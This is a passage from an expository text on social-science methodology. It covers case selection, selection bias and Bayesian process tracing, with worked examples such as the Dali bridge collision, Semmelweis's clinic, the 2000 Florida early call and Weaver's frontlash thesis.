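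An investigator who began at 50 percent should move to about 53 percent. Five independent cases, all with X, would bring the combined likelihood ratio to only 1.8. The scholars who found strict control of labour in five fast-growing economies were in roughly this position if such control was also common in slow-growing ones. Finding that X was absent would have been more informative, with a ratio of 0.10 / 0.20, or one half.

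A rare X can be stronger evidence than a common one. If 2 percent of ships have a loose wire, and the hypothesis predicts that 10 percent of ships that strike bridges have one, finding a loose wire gives a likelihood ratio of 5. But an investigator who chose the Dali because its collision involved a loose wire learns nothing further from the wire's presence.

So a mechanism test depends mainly on traces other than the outcome. Brady and colleagues describe such a test in research on the extinction of the dinosaurs. The geologist Walter Alvarez found a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction, with a concentration of iridium 90 times that of the earth's crust. The iridium might have come from an exploding star, or from an asteroid or comet. The extinction could not help Alvarez choose between these explanations, since it was the reason for studying that layer. But an exploding star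 should also have left plutonium-244, and none was found. Grains of shocked quartz in the clay, which are consistent with an impact, later strengthened the case. These traces help identify the source of the iridium. Whether the impact killed the dinosaurs is a separate question, and Brady and colleagues reported in 2006 that scientists had not reached a consensus on it.

George and Bennett reject testing a theory on the evidence that first suggested it, but they allow a test on new facts from the same case. An investigator who first suspected the wire because of its crimp marks should therefore test that suspicion on other evidence, such as the order in which the equipment failed.

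Evidence that a mechanism operated in one case shows that the mechanism can occur. This claim is modest, but useful to an engineer who had thought the sequence impossible. *Phase One* compares extreme cases to the high doses that cancer researchers use to study suspected carcinogens. A high dose can reveal how a substance causes harm, but ordinary doses may have different effects, especially if the harm begins only above some threshold.

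### The dispute over evidence from inside a case

In 1996, Collier and Mahoney accepted the psychologist Donald Campbell's argument that one case can yield many observations, which helps a researcher who has more explanations than cases. But they denied that evidence from inside a case could overcome the specific problem of selection bias. Civicness is less important among the best-performing governments than among governments in general, and a closer look at the best performers will reveal what else helped them but won't remove that difference.

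Eight years later the same two scholars, writing with Seawright, reached a different conclusion in the 2004 chapter *Claiming Too Much*. According to the summary by Collier and colleagues, the chapter accepted that selection bias can affect qualitative researchers who compare cases, but argued that it need not arise when they rely on causal-process observations from within a case. It also rejected the analogy between within-case analysis and regression. On this view, a set of cases with the same outcome is useless for regression but can still be fruitful for a researcher who examines the evidence within each case.

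The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Take the region from the earlier scatterplot with a civicness score of 60, whose government needed at least 58 points from some other source to enter the sample. Suppose a researcher traces that government's history and finds that a rich economy paid for its excellent administration. The finding may be entirely correct, regardless of how the region entered the sample. But if the researcher then concludes that civicness matters little to good government, the 1996 warning applies in full. Collier and Mahoney had asked whether a close study of selected cases could recover the strength of a relationship across all cases. The 2004 chapter defended such study as a way to find out what happened in the selected cases, and the cancellation of the selection terms supports that defence as long as selection depends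 only on X and Y.

George and Bennett defend studies without variation in the outcome on two grounds. Such studies can reveal that different causes lead to the same result, which methodologists call *equifinality*. They can also put a theory through what *Phase One* calls a "tough test". Arend Lijphart, for example, studied the Netherlands, a stable democracy whose people were sharply divided into religious and secular blocs. Many political scientists had believed that stable democracy required ties between citizens across such divisions. The Netherlands had the outcome without the supposedly necessary condition, so Lijphart could challenge this belief without studying an unstable democracy.

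George and Bennett acknowledge that single-case studies can suffer from selection bias and over-generalisation. They make the defence conditional on researchers testing a wide range of rivals to their preferred explanation, including those that participants in the events have proposed.

The political scientist Nathaniel Beck objected to the idea of a causal-process observation and suggested in 2006 that the term might be an oxymoron. As Brady and colleagues report the argument, Beck allowed that such evidence might help explain a single event, but he thought it contributed nothing in its own right to explaining general phenomena, which he saw as the central task of social science. He also did not see how it helped rule out rival explanations. Beck (2010), in *Causal Process "Observation"*, repeated that researchers cannot add such evidence to a quantitative data set in any meaningful way,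 and judged that the good advice in his opponents' book was standard research design.

The dispute is partly about terminology. Brady and colleagues agree that nobody observes causation directly, whether in a case or in a regression coefficient, and they accept "causal-process information" as an alternative term. They have the stronger argument about rival explanations, since a trace helps to rule out a rival whenever it is less probable under that rival, as the missing plutonium was. Collier, Brady and Seawright (2010) replied to Beck again in *Outdated Views of Qualitative Methods*, arguing that qualitative and quantitative research go wrong in partly different ways, so each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

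Beck's claim about general phenomena is harder to assess because general claims differ, as an example that Brady and colleagues use against Beck shows. In 1846 Ignaz Semmelweis took a post in one of the Vienna General Hospital's two maternity clinics. One trained doctors and the other trained midwives. Between 1839 and 1847, mothers died more than two and a half times as often in the doctors' clinic, mainly of childbed fever. Then a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Semmelweis recognised his disease as the one that was killing the mothers.

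Semmelweis took an interest in Kolletschka's death because of how Kolletschka died. Although it was only one case, it counted against the general claim that only women who had given birth could get the disease. It also suggested a mechanism, that medical students might be carrying something from corpses to the patients they examined, since they washed with soap but no disinfectant after autopsies. Midwives did not routinely attend autopsies. Beck was therefore wrong if he meant that a single case can never bear on a general claim.

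A single case chosen for its outcome cannot be used to estimate an average effect. In May 1847 Semmelweis required students and doctors to disinfect their hands with chloride of lime, and the death rate in their clinic fell to the level of the midwives' clinic. He needed those death rates to learn how many mothers' lives the rule could save, and could not have worked out the number from the death of his colleague Kolletschka.

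## Choosing which case to study

An accident investigator usually has no choice of case, because the agency has to explain the accident that happened. Researchers who want to know how a mechanism works may have dozens of candidates but time to study only one or two. *Selecting Cases for Comparative Sequential Analysis* mentions eighteen subtypes of case, each with its own logic of selection. Much of the advice on choosing cases to study mechanisms starts from whether X was present and whether Y occurred, which researchers often know about every candidate before they look closely.

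### The four combinations of X and Y

A case with both X and Y, such as the Dali, is well suited to testing a mechanism. The mechanism can have run from start to finish only in such a case, so that is where a researcher can look for evidence of every step. Choosing the case for its outcome does not invalidate this test.

A case with X but not Y can show where a mechanism stops. Suppose that a wire came loose on another ship and the breaker opened, but the crew restored full power before the ship reached the bridge. On the Dali, other faults prevented the crew from fully restoring power. The comparison would suggest that a loose wire leads to a collision only when something also delays the return of power. If the other ship's wire was loose but never lost contact, the researcher would learn only about the first step in the mechanism.

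When Y occurred without X, something else must have caused it. A ship with sound wiring that hit a bridge is therefore a good case for finding other causes, once the researcher has made sure that nobody overlooked a loose wire. Jason Seawright recommends such deviant cases for finding measurement errors and omitted variables.

A case with neither X nor Y is seldom worth studying closely, since it has no outcome to explain and no suspected cause to trace. It can still serve as a comparison. For example, if the crimp marks found on the Dali's wire also appeared on ships whose wiring never failed, they would be weaker evidence of a bad connection.

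### The argument for typical cases

Beach and Pedersen (2018), in *Selecting appropriate cases when tracing causal mechanisms*, make the preference for cases with both X and Y a rule. When the mechanism is the main interest, they would select only typical cases, which have X, Y and the contextual conditions that the mechanism requires. They would study a deviant case to discover a cause or condition that the theory had left out, by tracing the mechanism until it breaks down.

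Their rule follows from how they think about causes. They regard a mechanism as a system of interacting parts that transmits causal force from X to Y, so a case that lacks either one cannot contain the whole working system. They also treat causation as *asymmetric*, so explaining why Y occurs does not also explain why it fails to occur. A loose wire may explain why a ship hit a bridge, but a tight wire hardly explains why another ship passed safely. Finally, they treat causation as *deterministic*, meaning that the outcome always follows if the cause and all the required conditions are present. On this view, luck cannot explain why a ship with a loose wire missed the bridge, so it makes sense to search for the missing condition.

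Researchers who reject determinism have less reason to expect such a search to succeed. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman expect probabilistic models to be more realistic for most of social science. If they are right, some mechanisms will break down by chance.

Beach and Pedersen also want the cases to be causally homogeneous, so that a finding in one can carry over to others. But a researcher cannot establish this from X and Y alone. In the earlier invented example, 200 ships had loose wires and hit bridges, but bad fuel caused half of the crashes. All 200 look typical on X and Y, so a researcher has to examine the traces to tell the two groups apart.

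Researchers who use a regression to choose a case are usually advised to study one close to the fitted line. Hertog, in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, argues that even there the statistical model gives no reliable estimate of the effect in that case. A case can lie on the line because X had its average effect, or because X had no effect and other factors made up the difference. To test an existing hypothesis about a mechanism, Hertog recommends cases with a stronger outcome than the model predicts. But other causes often contribute unusually strongly to such outcomes, as with the uncivic but well-governed region in the truncation example, so a researcher who follows this advice should expect to test more rival explanations.

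### Why any combination can be the best one

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, in *Case Selection*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences* (2023), reject general rules of this kind. They show that the most informative combination depends on what the researcher already believes and wants to know. Their example is abstract, so let X be a drug, Y recovery from an infection, and K the strain of the infection. Half of all patients take the drug, and they recover at these rates:

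| | Untreated (X = 0) | Treated (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild strain (K = 0) | 100% | 50% |
| Severe strain (K = 1) | 0% | 90% |

A laboratory test for the strain can show whether the drug caused a treated patient's recovery. If the strain was severe, the drug was responsible, since nobody recovers from that strain untreated. If it was mild, the patient would have recovered anyway. The test can also show whether the drug kept a treated patient ill. It prevented recovery if the strain was mild, but made no difference if the strain was severe. Testing an untreated patient adds no information, because the strain can already be inferred from the outcome.

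The same test can help a researcher estimate the drug's average effect. Write κ for the share of patients with the severe strain. The average effect on the chance of recovery is

0.9κ − 0.5(1 − κ) = 1.4κ − 0.5

Suppose the researcher thinks κ is either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. The average effect is then either about −0.03 or about 0.43. Let p be the probability that κ is two thirds. Humphreys and Jacobs measure the researcher's uncertainty by the variance p(1 − p), which starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researcher can choose values of X and Y, ask for one patient with those values, and have the strain identified.

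| Patient | Chance of finding the severe strain | p if severe | p if mild | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | .63 | .62 | .29 | .224 |
| Treated, still ill | .19 | .76 | .44 | .234 |
| Untreated | Already known | .50 | .50 | .25 |

The treated patient who recovered is the best choice, mainly because the researcher is less sure what the laboratory will find. A treated patient who stayed ill probably has the mild strain, so the test will usually add little information. The gain is small in either case.

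Humphreys and Jacobs then change the model in a way that reverses the advice. Half of the untreated patients now recover whichever strain they have. The drug cures everyone with strain K = 1 and nobody with strain K = 0. A treated patient who recovered must have had K = 1, so testing for the strain adds nothing. For an untreated patient who stayed ill, the test shows whether the drug would have worked. With the same two possibilities for κ, testing one such patient would lower the expected variance to .222, while testing a treated patient would leave it at .25. In this model, a case with neither X nor Y is more useful than a case with both.

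This result shows that Beach and Pedersen's rule fails as general advice on choosing cases, but it doesn't count against using the rule for their own purpose, which is to trace how a cause produces its effect. K changes the drug's effect but is not a step in how the drug works. Studying a patient who never took the drug can help show whether it would have worked, but not how it attacks the infection.

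### What prior knowledge and a second case add

In the drug example, K was easy to interpret because the researcher knew the recovery rates for each strain. Humphreys and Jacobs also consider a researcher who suspects a chain X → M → Y but doesn't know whether either link is positive or negative. If X and Y are both present, finding M would fit two positive links and finding M absent would fit two negative links equally well, so the researcher would learn nothing about the average effect either way. One case becomes informative if the researcher can rule out negative links. Two cases can be informative even without that assumption, because the researcher can see whether M varies with X and Y.

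They compare pairs of cases drawn from a set of six: two with both X and Y, two with neither, one with only X and one with only Y. With negative links ruled out, looking for M in one case with both and one with neither gives an expected variance of .0151 for the average effect, compared with .0156 for two cases with both and .0173 for the two mixed cases. After one positive case, a case with neither X nor Y is therefore slightly more useful than a second positive case, but the difference is too small to justify much extra travel or archive work.

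Simulations by Humphreys and Jacobs also complicate the advice of King and colleagues, who recommend choosing cases that differ in X and warn against selecting on X and Y together. When the simulations made no assumption about the direction of effects, the best strategy was often to choose cases with particular combinations of X and Y. Pairs of cases that shared the outcome Y = 1 but differed in X also generally did better than pairs that shared X = 1 but differed in Y. Humphreys and Jacobs accept the older advice for a researcher who only compares X with Y, but it does not carry over to one who looks within the cases for a third variable.

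Researchers may learn more about the case that interests them by studying a different one. An investigator might find out more about the Dali's wire by pulling on similar wires aboard a sister ship, if that shows how such connections usually fail. Humphreys and Jacobs give a two-case example in which looking for M in case A reduces uncertainty about case B more than looking for K in B itself. But their numbers are weak support for the idea. Looking for M in A lowers the expected variance only from .190 to .188, while looking for K in B gives .193. Adding evidence cannot raise expected variance, so the simulation error must be about as large as the gain.

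### Expected information and "most likely" cases

Fairfield and Charman (2022), in a chapter also called *Case Selection*, recommend as a general principle choosing cases that maximise the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the evidence in a case should reduce the researcher's uncertainty about the rival hypotheses. Information theorists measure it in bits, where one bit settles a fifty-fifty question. In the first version of the drug example, the treated patient who recovered is worth about .075 bits and the treated patient who stayed ill about .047, the same ranking as with the variance.

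Researchers can seldom make this calculation for a real case. Fairfield and Charman's position, as Bennett (2022) summarises it in *A Seminal Achievement*, is that nobody knows what evidence a case contains, or how strongly it will favour one hypothesis, before gathering it. They conclude that researchers should worry less about finding the best case, since they can expect to learn something from almost any, and should be open about practical reasons for their choice. A researcher who looks for only one clue can still learn nothing, like the doctor who tests an untreated patient for a strain that the outcome has already revealed.

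In a talk reported in the University of Washington's *Bayesian Guidelines for Case Selection* (2019), Fairfield advises researchers to look for variety among the cases they study. They need not list every possible case before they start, or avoid a case because it has several plausible causes. To decide between two mechanisms that might link X to Y, Fairfield recommends choosing a case that conforms to the general claim that X causes Y. Beach and Pedersen agree on this last point, although their ideas about causation differ from Fairfield's.

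Beach and Pedersen also reject two labels that many case-study researchers rely on, as does Fairfield. A *most-likely* case is one in which a theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there counts heavily against the theory. Success counts heavily in a theory's favour in a *least-likely* case, where the theory should have trouble. The labels go back to the political scientist Harry Eckstein, and Ingo Rohlfing describes them as one of the few things in qualitative research that nobody seemed to dispute until Beach and Pedersen did. Beach and Pedersen argue that the labels conflict with the assumptions behind tracing mechanisms. If a mechanism always works when its cause and conditions are present, it is unclear what it would mean for a case to be more or less likely. Fairfield objects that researchers do not define either label consistently.

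Bennett is not ready to give up the labels. A doctor who learns that a patient has a BRCA1 mutation will think ovarian cancer more likely in that patient than in women generally, even before testing for cancer. Bennett sees this as a prior probability that belongs to the case, and thinks researchers have similar expectations about countries or wars. Fairfield and Charman reply in the same symposium that probabilities belong to hypotheses. They accept that the doctor's hypothesis about one patient has its own prior, but say the doctor is using a theory of cancer to make a diagnosis rather than testing the theory. Bennett suspects that the disagreement may be only about words.

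For a claim about a single case it probably is, since both sides would let an investigator start with a prior for "the loose wire blacked out the Dali". The labels can do more harm when a researcher uses them instead of comparing rival theories. Suppose a theory gives a 30 percent chance of some result in an unfavourable case, and the result occurs. The result is strong evidence for the theory over a rival that gave it a 3 percent chance, but no evidence over a rival that also gave it 30 percent, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

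### What simulated comparisons add

Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested selection rules on artificial data. They generated cases in which the outcome was the sum of X, one confounding factor Z and random noise, with a true effect of X equal to 1. Each of eleven rules then picked two cases, i and j, from the same pool. They calculated the effect from that pair as

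(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) / (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)

and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each setting. Their measure of error is the root mean squared error, which is the typical distance between the calculated effect and the true one, with extra weight on large misses. With a pool of 100 cases and no correlation between X and Z, five of the rules performed as follows:

| How the rule picks two cases | Error |
|---|---|
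| Largest difference in X, smallest difference in Z | 0.36 |
| Largest difference in X | 0.41 |
| Largest differences in X and Y, smallest in Z | 1.56 |
| Largest difference in Y | 12.8 |
| At random | 17.3 |

The best strategy was to choose cases that differed as much as possible in X and as little as possible in Z, while ignoring Y. It still ranked at or near the top when Plümper and colleagues correlated X with Z or weakened the effect of X. Choosing a pair for its large difference in Y works badly because noise and Z usually account for much of that difference, but the formula attributes all of it to X. The exact errors of the worst rules mean little, since one pair with almost identical values of X can produce an enormous error. For example, the error of random selection was 6.0 with a pool of 60 cases and 17.3 with a pool of 100.

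These results apply to comparisons, because the simulated researcher calculates an effect from the X and Y of two cases and never looks for a trace inside either. In the simulations, "selecting on Y" also means seeking the largest difference in Y, whereas an accident investigator takes a case with Y = 1 and may have no second case. So the simulations do not show that the Dali was a bad case for testing the loose-wire mechanism. They do apply when an investigator wants to compare the Dali with another voyage. The other ship should have sound wiring but otherwise resemble the Dali in age, design and route, and the investigator should choose it without considering whether it hit anything. Plümper and colleagues apply the same logic to comparing one case before and after a change. They also found that errors roughly doubled for the better rules when the outcome was yes or no, as a bridge strike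 is.

### A procedure for choosing

Humphreys and Jacobs recommend working out what each case might reveal before choosing one. Even rough guesses can show a large difference between candidates. Suppose two ships with loose wires have hit bridges, and the investigator thinks the wire and bad fuel are equally likely explanations for each. On the first ship, the data recorder kept running. There is a 90 percent chance that it shows the breaker opening first if the wire was to blame, and a 10 percent chance if the fuel was. On the second ship, the recorder failed, and the chances that the crew would recall the breaker opening first are 60 and 50 percent. Studying the first ship would reduce the expected variance from .25 to .09, but studying the second would reduce it only to .247. Both ships have the same X and Y, so the difference comes entirely from their records.

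A researcher with several candidates can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, its main rivals, and whether the question is about one case or a population.
2. Do some preliminary reading on the most promising candidates, and check that X and Y are right.
3. For each candidate, list what a search might find and estimate how probable each finding is under each hypothesis.
4. Work out what to conclude from each finding, and how much uncertainty would remain on average.
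5. Choose the candidate that leaves the least uncertainty for the time and access available.

The researcher should record the reasons for choosing a case before studying it closely, including practical ones such as an open archive or a familiar language. Bennett also advises listing the cases the researcher almost chose, because reviewers often ask why a study left out a case they consider promising. The record should include any traces the researcher already knew about when choosing, so that readers can judge whether those traces influenced the choice.

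## Testing rival mechanisms against the record of one case

An investigator who has chosen a case still has to find out which of several mechanisms produced its outcome. Investigators usually list the rival mechanisms, break each into steps, predict the traces each step should leave, search the record for those traces, and then update the probability of each mechanism. They should make the predictions before the search, because someone who already knows the record can make almost any explanation fit it.

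### From rivals to predicted traces

Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, advise researchers to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals, not just with the claim that it is false. Nobody can judge how likely a piece of evidence would be under "some other cause" without knowing what that cause is. The list of rivals can never be complete, but researchers can leave out far-fetched ones. For example, a researcher studying the fall of the Maya need not include an alien attack. If astonishing evidence of one turned up, the researcher would add it and redo the analysis.

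The rival explanations should also be mutually exclusive, which is harder to achieve. Susan Stokes studied Latin American presidents who promised protectionist policies and then adopted free-market reforms. She considered two explanations, that the presidents thought the reforms would serve voters best and that they wanted to profit corruptly from the reforms. A president could have had both motives, so Fairfield and Charman suggest five rival explanations, ranging from mainly serving voters to mainly seeking corrupt profit.

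Evidence for one explanation counts against another only if they compete. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, describes Sherry Zaks's distinction between explanations that exclude each other, those that work independently, and those that combine to produce the outcome. The Dali's loose wire and the faults that delayed recovery are an example of the last kind.

Each rival also needs a *prior*, its probability before the new evidence. Fairfield and Charman recommend giving rivals equal priors when nothing favours one of them, but those priors depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. Someone guessing a stranger's hair colour might give red a prior of one in two if the options are "red" and "not red", but one in six if the options are six common colours.

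Suppose an investigator has three explanations for the Dali's first blackout: the loose wire, contaminated fuel and a faulty transformer. Based on some background knowledge, the investigator gives the wire a probability of .30 and the other two .35 each. These numbers, like those in the next few paragraphs, are invented. The investigator then writes down what evidence each mechanism should have left. If the wire caused the blackout, the breaker should have opened while the generators were running normally. If the fuel caused it, the generators should have slowed first, and fuel samples should contain water or dirt.

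### What a trace is worth

*Bayes' theorem* gives the rule for updating. In its simplest form it uses odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rivals:

new odds = old odds × P(trace | hypothesis) / P(trace | rivals)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a search fails to find the trace, the ratio becomes

(1 − P(trace | hypothesis)) / (1 − P(trace | rivals))

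Process tracers often classify evidence using four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named. Collier defines each test by whether passing it is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis, and illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story about the murder of a racehorse trainer, John Straker.

Passing a *straw in the wind* test is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. Straker's pocket contained a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, which only hints at a money problem. Passing a *hoop test* is necessary, so failing it eliminates the hypothesis, but passing it proves little. Simpson owned a possible murder weapon, so he remained a suspect. Passing a *smoking gun* test is sufficient but not necessary. Somebody had drugged the stable boy's curried mutton, and since the dish came from Straker's household, the plan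 must have begun there. Passing a *doubly decisive* test is both necessary and sufficient, but single pieces of evidence this strong are rare in social science.

A strict hoop test uses a trace that is certain to appear if the hypothesis is true, and a strict smoking-gun test uses one that cannot appear if any of the rivals is true. Real traces only come close to these limits. The table shows how typical probabilities for such traces change a prior of .30.

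| Test | Probability of the trace if the hypothesis is true | Probability if a rival is true | New probability if found | New probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | .60 | .50 | .34 | .26 |
| Hoop | .95 | .60 | .40 | .05 |
| Smoking gun | .70 | .10 | .75 | .13 |
| Doubly decisive | .95 | .05 | .89 | .02 |

For the smoking gun, the old odds are .30/.70, or about .43. The likelihood ratio is .70/.10 = 7, so the new odds are 3 to 1, a probability of .75. For the hoop test, finding the trace multiplies the odds by only .95/.60, or about 1.6, while its absence multiplies them by .05/.40, or one eighth.

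The absence of a smoking gun is also evidence, but its strength varies. In the table, it lowers the probability from .30 to .13. If the trace were ten times rarer under both hypotheses, with probabilities of .07 and .01, finding it would still raise the probability to .75, but its absence would lower it only to about .29. Both traces count as smoking guns, so the four names do not reflect this difference. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, proposed moving beyond the criteria of necessity and sufficiency.

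The same clue can also be a different test for different readers. Simpson was a timid man, and the killer had struck a savage blow. Collier notes that a reader who thinks timid men never commit such murders will treat this as a failed hoop test and rule Simpson out. A reader who thinks they rarely do will treat it as a straw in the wind. Assigning probabilities makes the disagreement explicit, because each reader has to state how unlikely such a murder is.

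A missing trace is weaker evidence against a hypothesis if the search was poor. In the hoop test, suppose the trace exists with the probabilities shown, but the investigator would find an existing trace only half the time. The chance of finding it is then .475 under the hypothesis and .30 under the rivals. Finding nothing lowers the probability of the hypothesis from .30 to .24, instead of to .05.

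Before looking, an investigator cannot expect a search to raise the probability of the favoured hypothesis. In the smoking-gun example, the chance of finding the trace is .30 × .70 + .70 × .10 = .28. Finding it raises the probability to .75, and not finding it, which has a 72 percent chance, lowers the probability to .125. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is .30, the same as the prior. An investigator who expects every search to raise the probability is therefore misjudging either the evidence or the prior.

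Likelihood ratios multiply when traces are independent under each hypothesis. Five independent straws in the wind like the one in the table would raise a probability of .30 to about .52. But if two crew members agreed on their account beforehand, the second statement adds almost nothing to the first, so its ratio is close to 1.

The figure for the rivals as a group can also hide a strong competitor. Suppose the breaker would open first with a probability of .70 if the wire was to blame, .02 if the fuel was, and .18 if the transformer was. The two rivals have equal priors, so their average is .10, and finding the trace again raises the wire's probability to .75. The fuel's probability falls from .35 to .025, but the transformer's falls only to .225. The next search should therefore be for evidence that distinguishes the wire from the transformer.

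### The early call in Florida

Henry Brady's study of the 2000 US presidential election shows how much a few such steps can weaken a claim. Florida decided the election. Ten of its counties, in the western Panhandle, are an hour behind the rest of the state, and they strongly favoured George W. Bush. FAIR, a media watchdog, reports that NBC declared Al Gore the winner of Florida at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time, 11 minutes before the Panhandle's polls closed. Other networks followed, but ABC waited until 8:02.

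John Lott argued that the false call had persuaded Bush supporters not to vote. According to Collier, Brady set out to test the claim that Bush lost at least 10,000 votes. Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, gives Lott's estimate as 7,500 to 37,500. Lott obtained this estimate from a regression comparing changes over time in different groups. Brady instead calculated how many people the call could have reached and deterred. Clarke reconstructs the calculation as follows.

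| Who remains | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People in the ten counties who intended to vote | | 379,000 |
| Had not yet voted when the call came | 1 in 90 | 4,200 |
| Heard the call | 1 in 5 | 840 |
| Supported Bush | 2 in 3 | 560 |
| Stayed away because of the call | 1 in 10 | 56 |

The arithmetic is right, since the four shares multiply to 1 in 6,750 and 379,000 divided by 6,750 is about 56. Brady based the share of late voters partly on evidence that turnout in Florida was not unusually high in the last hour of voting in 1996. The other shares came from research on media audiences, support for Bush in the Panhandle, and studies of how voters respond to early calls. The figure of 56 assumes that the call deterred no Gore supporters. If it deterred them at the same rate as Bush supporters, 28 of them stayed away too, and Bush's margin shrank by only 28 votes.

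The 4,200 is the least certain number. Florida's polls are open for twelve hours, so if all 379,000 people had voted at an even rate, about 6,300 would have come in the last twelve minutes. Early and postal votes explain at least part of the difference. Using 6,300 would raise the final figure from 56 to 84. Clarke also suspects that 379,000 is the number of people who voted, not the number who intended to. Adding 10,000 lost voters would increase that number by less than 3 percent.

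The shares can be multiplied only if each one holds for the people left after the previous step. Late voters might have been more likely than others to have a car radio on. Lott's claim fails regardless, because even if all 4,200 late voters had supported Bush, heard the call and gone home, the loss would have been less than half of 10,000. In Van Evera's terms, the claim fails a hoop test, because it requires thousands more late voters than there were. With Brady's other shares, a loss of 10,000 would have required 750,000 people still waiting to vote, about twice the number of voters in the whole region for the whole day.

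Clarke points out in a footnote that Brady's calculation omits an earlier mistake, which Lott's estimate also seems to cover. The networks had reported that Florida's polls were closed although the Panhandle's were open for another hour. If people voted at an even rate, about 31,600 would have voted in that hour. For Bush to lose 7,500 votes, the report would have had to reach more than a third of them and stop every Bush supporter it reached from voting. Gore supporters would presumably have believed it too, which would have halved the damage to Bush's margin. Lott's lowest estimate is therefore still implausible, but Brady's figure of 56 does not rule it out.

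Clarke points out that the call could have lost Bush a vote only if somebody heard it and stayed away from the polls as a result. Brady could therefore refute the claim by showing that too few people did both. To show that a cause did produce an outcome, an investigator has to establish every link in at least one causal chain, and process tracing is most open to criticism when it attempts this.

### Whether one step caused the next

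Rosa Runhardt objects to Kristin Bakke's account of suicide bombing in Chechnya because evidence that each step happened does not show that one step caused the next. This objection applies to process tracing in general. Clarke raises the same problem by asking what process tracers use in place of the assumption that statistical methods rely on.

To estimate how resource wealth affected the length of El Salvador's civil war, a statistician would collect data on many civil wars and assume that one formula describes how long each tends to last. This assumption, which methodologists call *unit homogeneity*, lets the researcher use other wars to estimate how long El Salvador's war would have lasted with less wealth. Process tracers do not use a large population of cases like this, and Clarke finds that they have not explained what replaces it. They often say they use "diagnostic evidence" or "pattern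 matching", but by most accounts of science all evidence fits those descriptions.

Even if each event in a chain causes the next, the first may not cause the last. In an example Clarke adapts from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, heavy investment in American railways in the 1890s reduced investment in canals and roads, which kept transport costs high. Each link may be real, but the investment also made the railways more efficient, which lowered costs. Whether it raised or lowered costs overall depends on which effect was stronger.

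Ruling out one mechanism can be just as misleading, because the cause may have worked through another. Suppose a historian shows that Israel would have been founded in 1948 even without the Jewish refugees who had reached Palestine since 1933. The rise of Nazism could still have led to Israel's founding through the war's damage to Britain's economy and ability to govern Palestine. Brady did not have this difficulty, because a television call could hardly keep anyone from voting unless news of it reached them.

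Runhardt's remedy is to compare the case with others that are sufficiently similar but lack the step being tested. For Bakke's study, these would be conflicts that resemble the Second Chechen War but that no foreign insurgents joined. Wang objects that such conflicts are hard to find, because wars almost always differ in some way that matters. The objection is weaker for machines, because an engineer can loosen the same kind of wire on a sister ship, and a developer can sometimes rerun an AI system's task with one step removed. Choosing comparison cases can also reintroduce selection bias, so a researcher studying Chechnya would have to choose the other conflicts without regard to whether they involved suicide bombing.

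Wang also argues that comparison isn't the only possible evidence for a causal claim. Saying that X caused Y implies something about what would have happened without X, but the evidence doesn't have to come from cases without X. The outcome itself may show signs of what caused it.

### Evidence in the details of the outcome

Wang's proposal starts from the idea, taken from the philosophy of causation, that the details of an effect usually depend on the details of its cause. If Billy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, then throwing the rock later would have broken the bottle later, and throwing it harder would have scattered the glass differently. Likewise, different causes of the same kind of outcome tend to produce different versions of it.

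An investigator can therefore ask how likely some feature F of the outcome would be if X caused it, and how likely if X did not:

P(F | X caused Y) / P(F | X did not cause Y)

Bennett used timing in this way to study why the Soviet Union did not use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Soviet policy changed when leaders would have absorbed the lessons of their failed intervention in Afghanistan. This timing favoured learning as the explanation over shifts in the balance of power or the ruling coalition.

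Researchers can use this evidence even when they chose the case for its outcome. Y's occurrence does not favour any rival mechanism, but the timing and content of Y can, if neither influenced the choice of case.

Wang's main example is Vesla Weaver's study of the punitive crime laws that the US Congress passed between about 1965 and 1972. Weaver argued for a mechanism called *frontlash*, in which the losers of one political conflict regain power by taking up a new issue. She argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up the issue of crime to regain control over racial matters. Weaver considered two rival explanations. Politicians may have been responding to rising crime, or they may have been following a *backlash* among white voters who resented civil rights protests and riots.

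Several facts count against the crime explanation. Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 federal bills against taking part in riots between 1965 and 1969, although crime was rising fastest in rural areas and property crime was the fastest-growing category. Crime had also been rising for almost a decade before conservatives made it a lasting national issue, and Richard Nixon's 1960 campaign speeches did not feature it.

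The riot penalties are much weaker evidence against backlash, since voters angry about riots would have wanted such penalties. Here Weaver relied on timing and on a technical amendment. Opinion polls showed little public concern about crime until 1966, after it had become a campaign theme and after the first legislative proposals. That counts against the idea that voters led politicians on the issue. The amendment, to the Safe Streets Act of 1968, sent federal police money to the states instead of directly to cities. This moved control of the money from city governments, where liberal Democrats and Black officials often had influence, to governors, some of whom were hostile to civil rights. Few voters would have known the difference, so public anger is a poor explanation for the amendment.

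But another rival mechanism would explain the amendment at least as well. Many Republicans favoured giving power to the states for reasons unconnected with crime or race, and they could have sent the money to governors without any plan to regain racial control. A second amendment, which let police forces receive the money without complying with the Civil Rights Act, is harder to explain this way. Weaver also found that the leading sponsors had opposed civil rights laws and had already used crime as an argument against integration. These details make a strategic motive likely, although a believer in states' rights might also have opposed federal conditions on grants.

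In Wang's reconstruction, these features test only the link from the conservatives' plan to the bills they promoted. Determining whether the bills would have passed without the conservatives' efforts requires other evidence.

The method also depends on knowledge from outside the case. To say that public anger rarely produces technical amendments, a researcher must know something about voters and legislatures elsewhere. Clarke sees nothing wrong with this. Process tracers already trust a witness's confession more than a boast because they know how people usually behave. Relying on such knowledge is less demanding than assuming unit homogeneity, but the test of a link can be no better than the general knowledge behind it. Wang calls the method a partial solution, one of several tools that process tracers need.

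### Bounds on the probability that X caused Y

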